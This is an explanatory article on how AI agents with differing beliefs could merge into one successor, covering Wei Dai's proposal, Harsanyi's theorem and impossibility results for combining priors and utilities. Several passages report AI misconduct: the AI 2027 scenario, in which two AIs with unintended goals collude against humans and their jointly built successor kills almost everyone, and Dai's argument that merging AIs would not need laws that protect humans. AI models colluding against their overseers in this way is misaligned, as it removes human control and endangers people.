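# How AI agents with different beliefs could merge into a single successor

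## What it means for AI agents to merge

In a merger, two or more AI agents stop acting separately, build one new agent together and hand their resources over to it. The new agent pursues a mix of their goals, in proportions they agreed on beforehand. The agents that negotiate the merger are its parties, and the agent they build is their successor. People who write about advanced AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly as a way for rival systems to avoid fighting each other or continually policing contracts. The mathematics comes from welfare economics, where John Harsanyi worked out in the 1950s how a group's preferences must relate to those of its members. His result fits a merger well when the parties differ only in their goals, but badly when their beliefs differ too.

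### Trading or merging

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list in July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side lacks information that the other holds. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which are the losses a company bears for as long as it exists because its managers and employees serve their own interests as well as the owners'.

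Dai argued that AIs might avoid them. Two AIs could build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scales of how much an agent values each outcome), then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Unlike an employee, the third AI would have no private interests to rein in, because its goals would be the ones the parties gave it. Each party would need to check only once, while the new AI was being built, that it would optimise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, presumably because each side can watch the new AI being built, whereas an existing AI could show its rival a doctored copy of its code. How the check would work is a separate problem.

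If the check works, merging reduces the resources needed for enforcement, but the parties still have to bargain over the weights, and they do so once, with everything they own at stake. Dai nevertheless concluded that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals left. AIs that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might get the same benefit by each adopting a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai noted that this process could stop just short of a singleton, because the last two groups would have no third party to verify their changes.

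In 2019, Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably be able to coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by merging. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans should care mainly about whether future AIs obey the law, because the law that keeps the peace among AIs would also protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on that law to protect them. If merging makes AIs more competitive, an AI that cannot merge is also at a disadvantage. Dai suspected that this would be true of a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, because it seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way.

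These arguments are all based on costs, and no experiment has tested them. They also assume that AIs have utility functions definite enough to combine, which critics doubt.

### A merger in fiction

A more recent description of rivals merging appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025 as a forecast. In its "race" ending, an American AI named Agent-5 and a Chinese AI named DeepCent-2 have different goals, neither of which their makers intended, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029 they propose, as the centrepiece of a peace treaty, that a jointly designed successor named Consensus-1 replace them both. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, although officially it wants both nations to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

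Kokotajlo and colleagues think designing such a successor is impossible today but will be easy later, because developers who could make a superintelligence follow a written specification could also make it follow a treaty. They expect replacing the old systems to be the tricky part. Their story is some evidence that forecasters take Dai's idea seriously, but not that the idea would work. In the story, the successor inherits its predecessors' values, but the story doesn't mention their beliefs.

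AIs can also make deals without merging in this sense. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from the group behind the first one, reuses the name Consensus-1 for a different kind of system. Three AIs divide outer space, half for one and a quarter for each of the others, and build Consensus-1 to enforce the division. All three continue to exist and keep their separate goals, so Consensus-1 is closer to a court than to a successor.

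Machine-learning engineers also use "merging" to mean averaging the weights of two neural networks of the same design. These weights are the millions or billions of internal numbers that training has set. Averaging them can combine the networks' skills, but the result is not guaranteed to value a weighted mix of what the originals valued. Dai's merger combines goals, and the successor may have a different design from both parties. Below, "weight" always means a party's share of priority in the successor's goals.

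### The terms in one example

Suppose two AIs, A and B, claim the same stretch of desert. A wants only to build telescopes there, and B wants only to grow a forest.

A's utility function gives 0 to a desert without telescopes and 1 to one with a full-sized array. A's preferences about gambles determine the values in between. A smaller array gets 0.8 if A is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the full array and a 20% chance of none. B's utilities for trees are set the same way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains this method using fruit as an example.

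Nobody has yet drilled for groundwater. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before seeing some evidence, which here would be the result of a test well. For now, let A and B have the same prior, which gives a 75% chance that groundwater is present.

If they merge, their successor could pipe in water from the coast. This is reliable but expensive, leaving enough money for an array worth 0.5 to A and a forest worth 0.5 to B. It could instead drill wells, which are cheap. A would then get an array worth 0.8 whether or not there is groundwater, while B would get a forest worth 0.8 if there is groundwater and dead saplings worth 0 if there is none. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For B, the expected utility of the wells is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6.

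If they fail to agree, they fight. Each has a 30% chance of winning, in which case it can get everything it wants, and there is a 40% chance that the fighting ruins the land for both. Each party's outside option, which is what it expects to get without a merger, is therefore 0.3.

| Option | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
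| Pipeline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wells | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A party will refuse any merger that, by its own estimate of the chances, gives it less than its outside option. Outside options may also shape the weights. The LessWrong entry *value handshakes* includes a passage by the writer Scott Alexander in which two superintelligences merge into one that holds the values of both, in proportion to their strength or to each side's chance of winning a war. A and B are equally strong, so they would get equal weights.

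The Pareto condition is the least the parties could ask of their successor. It requires the successor to prefer one option to another whenever every party does. A and B both prefer wells to the pipeline, so a successor that built the pipeline instead would be choosing the option both of its makers like less. The weak form of the condition applies only when every party has a strict preference, as here. Stronger forms also constrain the successor when some or all of the parties are indifferent.

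### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about societies of people, but the result carries over directly. Suppose that each party ranks gambles by expected utility, that the successor does so too, and that the successor respects the Pareto condition. Then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of the parties' own:

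U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of A and B, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. (A constant may come on top, which changes no decision.)

Why a sum, and not a product or something more elaborate? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument that needs little more than a coin, and it adapts easily to the desert. Imagine for a moment that the land had room for a full array and a full forest together. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In one, heads brings both the array and the forest, and tails leaves the desert bare. In the other, heads brings the array alone and tails the forest alone. A has a 50% chance of its array either way, and B has a 50% chance of its forest either way. Both are indifferent, so the successor must be indifferent too. Put the bare desert at 0 on the successor's scale, and equal expected utility means

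½ U(both) = ½ U(array alone) + ½ U(forest alone).

Multiplying by two makes the value of the pair equal to the sum of the values of its parts. The same reasoning works for smaller arrays and smaller forests.

The rest follows from cases that concern only one party. A is indifferent between the 0.8 array and an 80% chance of the full one, and B does not care either way, so the successor must value the smaller array at 0.8 times the full one. It values the full array at w₁ and the full forest at w₂. Harsanyi's proof also assumed that the parties' outcomes can be freely combined like this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that later mathematicians did without this assumption, but that the resulting proof is less intuitive and its weights may not be unique.

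How much the parties learn about the weights depends on which Pareto condition they impose. Pivato sets out three in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the successor need only be indifferent between two options whenever all the parties are, a weight could be negative, and the successor would work against one of the parties. If it must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever every party does, no weight can be negative. If it must also prefer an option whenever at least one party prefers it and no party prefers the alternative, every weight is positive.

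The weak form is nearly sufficient by itself. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about an AI that would act on the combined preferences of humanity, contains a short argument for this. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two options, and we improve one by adding a tiny chance of something that everyone likes better. Everyone now strictly prefers the improved option, so the AI must as well. That holds however small the chance is, so the AI cannot have preferred the other option to begin with. The same argument works if we improve the other option instead, so the AI must have been indifferent too. The post concludes that an AI built on anything except a weighted sum may some day make a choice that is worse for every person it serves.

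None of this determines what the weights should be. A weight's size means little by itself because a utility scale has no natural unit. Multiplying A's utilities by ten and dividing A's weight by ten would give exactly the same successor. Economists have also argued for decades about whether Harsanyi's sum counts as utilitarianism, since utilities derived from gambles may not measure anyone's welfare. Parties to a merger can ignore that dispute because they want a successor that chooses well by their own preferences, and the utilities only need to represent those preferences.

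### The assumption of shared probabilities

The proof relies on both parties knowing that the coin is fair. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) explains why this matters. Economists use "risk" for situations where the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" for those where each person has to supply them, as in a horse race. Harsanyi dealt only with risk, where the probabilities are part of the description of each gamble, so the parties cannot disagree about them. If B thought that heads had a 70% chance, B would no longer be indifferent and would prefer the gamble in which the forest comes with heads, so that derivation of the sum would fail.

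AI researchers have often cited Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to build machines that maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this argument and notes in a footnote that it requires common beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) treats that requirement as a serious defect because it excludes agents with different priors.

In the desert example, A and B can settle every question about goals and still not have decided which machine to build. Suppose A still puts the chance of groundwater at 75%, while B, with a different prior, puts it at 20%, and they still agree on equal weights. If the successor uses a probability p, the wells are worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8p, or 0.4 + 0.4p, and they beat the pipeline whenever p is above 25%. A successor with A's prior would therefore dig wells, while one with B's prior would lay a pipeline.

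Differing beliefs matter because the successor's estimates will depend partly on its prior, and the parties have to choose that prior, or a method for arriving at it, before the successor exists. One participant in the discussion under the LessWrong post thought they hardly matter, since a sufficiently advanced AI could estimate the probabilities better than any of the people it serves. In a closing note for "nit-picking decision theorists" in 2008, Dai suggested combining the priors linearly, just like the utility functions. With equal shares, that gives groundwater a 47.5% chance, and the successor digs wells. But B expects only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from wells, against 0.3 from a fight, so it would refuse the merger. This leaves open which probabilities the successor should use when the parties' own differ.

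## Why different beliefs block an ordinary merger

In the desert example, B would refuse a successor that averaged the two priors, but the parties could still have merged by giving the successor B's prior, since both prefer the pipeline to a fight. In other cases, no prior is acceptable to both parties. Even when one is, the successor will go against a preference they share on some pair of options, unless it copies one party entirely. Economists, statisticians and philosophers proved several versions of this result between 1979 and 1995.

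### Two guesses at a safe

Dai came across the problem two months after first proposing mergers. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but their priors differ, so they have different combinations in mind.

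Acting alone, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from a try, against 2 from keeping its dollar, so both try. Now suppose they merge and give the successor the average of their priors. If each AI thinks the other's guess has no chance of being right, the successor gives each guess a 45% chance. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, less than the 2 from keeping the dollar, so the successor tries neither combination. Each AI can foresee that it would get 2 utils from merging, and it expects 2.7 from acting alone, so both refuse.

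The trouble comes from combining different beliefs with different values. The example only works if each AI values just the result of its own guess, as if the safe's contents went to whoever supplied the right combination. Suppose instead that each AI gained 3 utils whichever guess was right and lost 2 for every dollar that either of them spent. Each would then lose 4 utils by trying both combinations and gain at most 3, so neither would agree to it. Averaging their priors would also be harmless, because when two parties have the same utility function, an option's expected utility under the averaged prior is the average of the expected utilities they each assign it. The successor would therefore prefer whatever both AIs prefer.

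Giving a rival's guess no chance is a little extreme, so from here on we assume that each AI gives the other's guess 5%, which leaves 5% for all the remaining combinations. The average for each guess is then 47.5%, so a try is worth 1.425 and the successor still keeps both dollars.

Replacing the average with another prior doesn't solve the problem. A try costs 2 and the prize is worth 3, so the successor will try a combination only if it gives that combination a probability of at least ⅔. Only one combination opens the lock, so no prior can give two different guesses a probability of ⅔ each. Changing the weights doesn't help either, because the cost and the prize of a guess both go to the same AI, and any positive weight multiplies both equally. At least one AI will therefore see that the successor would ignore its guess, and will refuse to merge.

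Yet a machine that tried both combinations would give each AI the 2.7 it expects on its own, plus a share of whatever the merger saves. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. If so, we shouldn't expect AIs that represent groups to follow standard decision theory, which Dai thought was designed for individuals.

The same message contains an example in which only the goals differ. One AI gets 1 util if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 util if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor that adds up their utilities will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI will refuse. The AIs can solve this by tossing a coin, before they build the successor, to choose its goal. A coin toss doesn't solve the problem in the safe example, because if the AIs use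 it to choose whose combination the successor tries, each expects ½ × 2.7 + ½ × 2 = 2.35, which is still less than 2.7.

### The case of Dick and Jane

The safe example involves a single decision with rather special payoffs. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a more general result. They define a Bayesian agent as one that has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and maximises expected utility. They asked which Bayesian agents would respect every strict preference that two given Bayesian agents share. They worked through an example with two people called Dick and Jane.

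Dick gives an event E a 10% chance, and Jane gives it 30%. Both rank a reward r between the same worst and best rewards, whose utilities we can set to 0 and 1 for both of them. On this scale, Dick values r at 0.1 and Jane values it at 0.4. Let P be the probability that their successor gives to E, and U the utility that it gives to r. Every candidate successor is then a point (P, U), with Dick at (0.1, 0.1) and Jane at (0.3, 0.4).

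Preferences that Dick and Jane share limit the possible values of P and U. Both would rather bet on E to win the best reward than take a lottery with a 9% chance of it, and both would rather take a lottery with a 31% chance than bet on E. The same holds for 9.9% and 30.1%, and so on, so P must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Comparing r with such lotteries in the same way shows that U must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. The remaining candidates fill a box, with Dick at the bottom left corner and Jane at the top right. The midpoint (0.2, 0.25) still looks like a reasonable compromise.

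Seidenfeld and colleagues then used agreements about gambles that involve both E and r. The table lists a pair of such gambles that is enough for the argument. In any case the table doesn't list, a gamble pays the worst reward.

| Gamble | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| F | 80% chance of r | 3.5% chance of the best reward |
| G | 21.5% chance of the best reward | 20% chance of r |

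For Dick, F is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.035 = 0.0395, and G comes to exactly the same. For Jane, both are worth 0.1205. So both people are indifferent. Now improve F by adding a small extra chance e of the best reward, whether or not E happens. Dick and Jane both strictly prefer the improved F, so their successor must prefer it as well. If we write out the expected utility of each gamble for a successor at (P, U) and subtract, this requirement becomes

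(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) > 0.015 − e.

The inequality has to hold however small e is, so the product on the left must be at least 0.015. Inside the box, P is at most 0.1 away from 0.2 and U is at most 0.15 away from 0.25, so the product is at most 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. It reaches that value only when P and U are both as far as possible from those midpoints and in the same direction, which happens at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4). These points are Dick and Jane themselves, so every other point in the box fails.

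We can watch the midpoint fail by setting e at 0.005:

| Agent | Improved F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.0445 | 0.0395 |
| Jane | 0.1255 | 0.1205 |
| Midpoint successor | 0.073 | 0.083 |

The midpoint successor picks G, although both of the people it represents prefer F.

This is because an average of products usually differs from the product of the averages. The simple bet "r if E happens" is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to Dick and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to Jane, an average of 0.065. A successor that averages their beliefs and their values separately values the bet at 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Jane both thinks E is more likely and values r more, and separate averaging loses that connection. The midpoint successor therefore undervalues F, which pays r when E happens, and overvalues G, which pays r when E doesn't.

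### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose two Bayesian agents have different probabilities, and their utility functions differ by more than a change of scale, but they rank at least one pair of rewards the same way. Then the only Bayesian successors that satisfy the weak Pareto condition are copies of one agent or the other. Economists call the copied agent a dictator.

Under the strong Pareto condition, which also applies when one party prefers an option and the other is indifferent, no Bayesian successor is possible, not even a copy of Dick or Jane. Dick is indifferent between getting r for certain and a 10% chance of the best reward, while Jane prefers r. The condition therefore requires the successor to prefer r, but a copy of Dick would be indifferent. Similarly, a copy of Jane would be indifferent between r and a 40% chance of the best reward, but the condition requires it to prefer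 the lottery because Dick does.

The theorem applies only when Dick and Jane disagree about both beliefs and values. If they gave E the same probability, the box would shrink to a line, and by Harsanyi's theorem every point on that line would be an acceptable compromise between their values. If they disagreed only about the probability of E, every average of their probabilities would be acceptable, as it was for the AIs that valued the safe's contents jointly.

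The shared ranking serves a more technical purpose. It gives all three agents a common 0 and 1 on their utility scales. This requirement is mild. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that it always holds when lotteries are available and the parties' utility functions are neither the same nor exact opposites. In that case, some exchange of one lottery for another pleases Dick and leaves Jane indifferent, and some other exchange pleases Jane and leaves Dick indifferent. Both people then prefer a coin toss between the two improved lotteries to a coin toss between the two original ones.

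The proof also assumes state-independent utility, meaning that r is worth the same whether or not E happens. Gamble F gives r if E happens and gamble G gives r if E doesn't, and the calculation uses the same number U for both. This is reasonable for some rewards, but less so for an umbrella if E is rain, because an umbrella is worth more when it rains.

### What the other proofs assume

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied procedures that combine the members' beliefs and values into beliefs and values for the group, which then maximises expected utility. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also required the procedure to respect unanimous beliefs and to guarantee Pareto optimality, so that the group never chooses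 an option when another would be better for some member and worse for none, judged by each member's own beliefs. They proved that under every such procedure the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular member, the dictator.

This covers Dai's early suggestion of combining the utility functions linearly and then doing the same with the priors. It leaves open whether a procedure could succeed by considering beliefs and values together, perhaps by giving more weight to the beliefs about E of whichever agent has more at stake in it. The 1989 theorem rules that out for two agents. Seidenfeld and colleagues asked which successors were acceptable for a fixed pair of agents, so the result holds however the successor was chosen.

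Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, also started from one fixed set of preferences, but allowed any number of parties and used Leonard Savage's decision theory, which does not need lotteries with given odds. An agent has preferences between options whose results depend on events, and if those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can infer its probabilities and utilities from them. The axioms do require that events can be divided into ever less probable ones. Mongin again found that weak Pareto conditions lead to a dictator, given some technical restrictions, and that strong Pareto leads to no solution. So the impossibility does not depend on Dick and Jane agreeing about the odds of a lottery.

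The algebra behind Mongin's result is shorter than the argument with the box, and it shows where Harsanyi's theorem comes in. Each agent assigns an expected utility to every option, including options that depend on E. If the successor respects the Pareto condition, its expected utilities must be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, by much the same reasoning as Harsanyi's. Let w be Jane's share of the weight and 1 − w Dick's, and apply the sum to three options:

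- The best reward if E happens: P = 0.1 + 0.2w
- The reward r for certain: U = 0.1 + 0.3w
- The reward r if E happens: P × U = 0.01 + 0.11w

Multiplying the expressions for P and U gives 0.01 + 0.05w + 0.06w². This equals 0.01 + 0.11w only if w² = w, which means w is 0 or 1, so the successor must match either Dick or Jane exactly. Mongin described the constraint as overdetermined in the 1993 working-paper version of *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, because the successor's probabilities and utilities must each be a weighted combination of the parties' own, and their product must also be a weighted combination of the parties' products.

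With three or more parties, the technical restrictions start to matter. They require the parties to be sufficiently diverse. If no party's prior is a weighted combination of the others' priors (negative weights included), the successor must adopt one party's utility function. If the utility functions are independent in a similar sense, it must adopt one party's prior. If both conditions hold, it must copy one party entirely. Mongin adds that a successor that need only be indifferent whenever all the parties are could also have one party's prior and the exact opposite of that party's values.

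Without independence, real compromises can exist. Suppose two more people join Dick and Jane, one with Dick's beliefs and Jane's values, and the other with Jane's beliefs and Dick's values. The four value "r if E happens" at 0.01, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03. The average is 0.05, which is also the value the midpoint successor assigns. In this group, people who are more confident of E don't value r more on average, so averaging beliefs and values separately gives the same result as averaging the four valuations. The midpoint successor therefore respects everything the four agree on.

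Each additional event or reward that the AIs disagree about adds another product that has to balance. A real group of AIs would face many of both, so the products would balance only by coincidence or if the AIs had very similar opinions. Two parties who differ in both beliefs and values can never make them balance.

### Why small disagreements do not help

It would be natural to expect that two parties who almost agree could almost merge in the ordinary way. For any two parties, the gap between the average of the products and the product of the averages is

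w(1 − w) × (difference in probability) × (difference in utility).

For Dick and Jane with equal weights, the gap is ¼ × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.015, as in the proof. If they differed by only 0.002 about E and 0.003 about r, the gap would be 0.0000015. That is still more than zero, so we could construct gambles like F and G with an improvement smaller than the gap. Both people would prefer the improved gamble, but the midpoint successor would turn it down. Every mixture of the parties' values is acceptable when they agree completely about E, but any disagreement, however small, leaves only the two copies.

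Waiting for more evidence doesn't remove the disagreement either. Dick's odds on E are 1 to 9 and Jane's are 3 to 7, so Jane's odds are almost four times Dick's. If they see the same evidence and agree on how strongly it supports E, it multiplies both their odds by the same factor, and Jane's remain almost four times as high. After evidence that is nine times as likely if E is true as if E is false, Dick gives E a probability of 50% and Jane gives it 79%. Their probabilities get closer as both approach certainty, but they become equal only if the evidence is conclusive.

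The harm does shrink with the disagreement. In Dick and Jane's small world, where the best reward is worth 1, the midpoint successor overrides an agreement only if they would gain an average of 0.03 or less from it, which is twice the gap. If they differed by only 0.002 and 0.003, that limit would be 0.000003. Parties this close could build an imperfect successor and lose next to nothing on any one decision, though an agent that controls everything its makers once owned will make a great many decisions. The theorem is about respecting every shared preference, and parties who save enough by merging might accept a few violations. The AIs with the safe could not, because one gave a 90% probability to a guess that the other gave 5%, and the resulting loss was larger than anything else at stake.

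### Which assumptions the parties could drop

All of these proofs rely on several assumptions together, so the parties can avoid the result by giving up any one of them. They could decide not to build a single maximiser. They might keep some of their affairs separate, or build something like the machine that tries both combinations.

They could also give the successor a set of belief and value pairs instead of a single pair, and let it leave some options unranked. That is not enough by itself. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a broad class of preferences, including incomplete ones, and identifies cases in which the Pareto condition again forces the successor to ignore some parties. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers agents that have sets of priors. It adds a second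 condition to the usual Pareto condition: the successor may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one party does. A successor that meets both conditions can give weight to more than one party only if those parties share the same prior. To give weight to parties that don't, a successor with incomplete preferences has to relax one of the two conditions.

A range of compromises becomes possible if we give up state-independent utility and let an outcome's value vary with the state of the world. But in a 1991 sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish found that an agent's preferences then leave its probabilities badly underdetermined, and that the general impossibility returns once some further method identifies those probabilities.

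The remaining condition that could be dropped is the Pareto condition itself. Mongin was inclined, with many qualifications, to give it up for choices under uncertainty and keep it for judgements about outcomes. Some agreements may not deserve much respect, since the parties want the same thing only because their beliefs conflict. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021), following Mongin, calls this spurious unanimity. For example, the two AIs both want to try both combinations, but each expects the other's dollar to be wasted. If the successor may override agreements of this kind, the parties can look again for a single prior that it could use.

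## Giving the successor a compromise prior

The parties could keep the ordinary design of one prior and one utility function if they let the successor override spurious agreements. The argument for allowing this is persuasive when a government chooses for its citizens, but less so for a merger, because the parties can refuse to merge.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group considers the old way of life backward and expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that this way of life will disappear. The others love the old way of life, expect little traffic, and want the bridge for small conveniences. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once the people agree, but Mongin argues that their agreement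 gives the organisation no reason to build it.

An outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another. On Mongin's view, a bare preference is not a reason, so the observer has to look at why people prefer what they do. Here nobody is irrational, but the two groups' reasons conflict. At least one group has the wrong forecast, and one group hopes for the result the other would hate. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only after deciding which forecast and which values to accept, and the groups' agreement doesn't help with that decision.

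*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen are about to fight a duel to the death, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. The duel is therefore worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, so both want to fight. But one will gain 1 and the other will lose 5 whoever wins, so a successor that gave them equal weights would value the duel at −2, whatever its prior.

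Each gentleman wants to fight only if he believes his chance of winning is above five in six, and they cannot both be right. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) turn this into a general test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that trade between people with different tastes is not suspicious, because tastes cannot be wrong. But if people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. A shared preference should therefore count only if some single set of probabilities would lead every party to it.

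Dick and Jane's agreement on the improved gamble F fails this test. Given his values, Dick would prefer F to G only if E had a probability below about 13%, and Jane only if it were above about 27%. The midpoint successor turned F down whenever the improvement was smaller than 0.015. For exactly those improvements, no single probability of E would lead both of them to prefer F, so by this standard the successor did not override any agreement that mattered.

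The agreement about the safe fails too, since no single prior could justify trying both guesses.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the Pareto condition only for what they call lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have probabilities that all the parties agree on. Their restricted condition requires the successor to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every party is. They proved that a successor meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions and its prior is a weighted sum of their priors. Dai had suggested the same rule in 2008, without a proof. The weights for beliefs need not match the weights for values, and only stronger versions of the condition guarantee that no weight is negative.

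The half about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The half about priors is more surprising, because the condition applies only to events whose probabilities the parties agree on, yet it restricts what the successor can believe about events they dispute. This happens because disputed events can combine into an undisputed one. Suppose that E and F cannot both happen, and that A gives E a 40% chance and F 10%, while B gives E 10% and F 40%. Both parties give "E or F" a 50% chance, so both are indifferent between winning a prize if either happens and winning it if neither does. The successor must be indifferent too, so its probabilities for E and F must add up to 50%. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided as finely as we like, which creates infinitely many such constraints, and only a weighted sum of the parties' priors satisfies them all.

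### Averaging before or after the news

Dietrich objects that this rule conflicts with Bayesian updating, and shows it with a variant of the duel. The first gentleman has the same values as before. The second is reckless and values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both still value no duel at 0. With equal weights, the successor values a win for the first gentleman at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. The second gentleman may have a better weapon, in which case he would win.

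| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman's prior | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second gentleman's prior | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Under the average prior, the duel is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75, so the successor calls it off. When everyone then learns that the weapons are equal, a successor that started from the average prior crosses out the last column and rescales the other two to 83% and 17%. The duel is now worth +0.08, so the successor wants it to go ahead. If the gentlemen instead update before we average their opinions, the first becomes 94% sure that he is the stronger, and the second thinks it is 50–50. The average is 72%, which makes the duel worth −0.19, so the successor calls it off.

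The two procedures differ because updating an average gives more weight to whichever party thought the news more likely. The first gentleman had given equal weapons a 90% chance and the second 30%, so after the update the first one's opinion counts three times as much as the second's. Averaging their updated opinions afresh makes the weights equal again.

Dietrich's alternative keeps the weighted sum for values but combines beliefs geometrically. With equal shares, we multiply the two parties' probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale so the results add up to 100%. In the duel this gives 50%, 12% and 37% (rounded), and after the news 80% and 20%. The duel is then worth +0.01 whether the merging or the news comes first, because geometric averaging works on ratios. The first gentleman thinks he is 17 times as likely to be the stronger man as the weaker one, while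 the second thinks the two are equally likely. The geometric average of 17 and 1 is about 4.1, and learning that the weapons are equal changes none of these ratios.

Dietrich proved that this is the only kind of rule that meets three requirements. The group's preferences must change by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing, vary continuously with the members' preferences, and respect unanimous indifference, at least when all members have the same prior. The proof doesn't cover cases with exactly two possibilities, and it assumes that there is at least one possibility that nobody has ruled out.

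A successor that starts with an averaged prior and updates it by Bayes' rule never contradicts itself, and the parties have to average only once. If the average is linear, though, the result depends on whether they merge before or after learning a piece of news. Dietrich points out that people could exploit this by delaying information. For example, a party might withhold the result of a test well until the merger was complete.

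Geometric averaging makes the successor's opinion depend on how finely the parties describe the possibilities. In the example with E and F, it gives each event 22%, so "E or F" gets 44%, although both parties put it at 50%. If nobody had distinguished E from F, "E or F" would have got 50%. Dietrich treats this as the main argument for linear averaging, but replies that people's own probabilities also shift when they become aware of finer possibilities. The agreement on 50% may not deserve much weight either, since A is mostly thinking of E and B mostly of F. Dietrich calls such agreements indirectly spurious, meaning that they rest on a shared belief that itself comes from conflicting beliefs.

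### Where the probabilities come from

Both averages ignore how the parties arrived at their probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) shows why that can be a mistake. In a simplified version of its example, one of four possibilities is true. A has learned that it is the first or the fourth, and B that it is the second or the fourth. Each gives the fourth a 25% chance. Their combined information proves that the fourth is true, but because both think it is probably false, the restricted Pareto condition makes the successor bet against it.

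Geometric averaging gets this case right because it rules out any possibility to which either party assigns zero probability. In Dai's original story about the safe, though, each AI assigns zero probability to the other's guess, so geometric averaging would make the successor certain that both guesses were wrong. The zeros in that story come from the AIs' priors, not from evidence as in the other example.

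In some cases both averages fail. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, either average is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Mongin used this example against linear averaging and against a revised Pareto principle that would respect only agreements based on shared rankings of both probabilities and outcomes.

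The parties to Dai's merger could avoid these mistakes because they hand over all their information. The successor can then reason from the evidence itself instead of inferring it from their conclusions, and has only the differences between their priors left to resolve.

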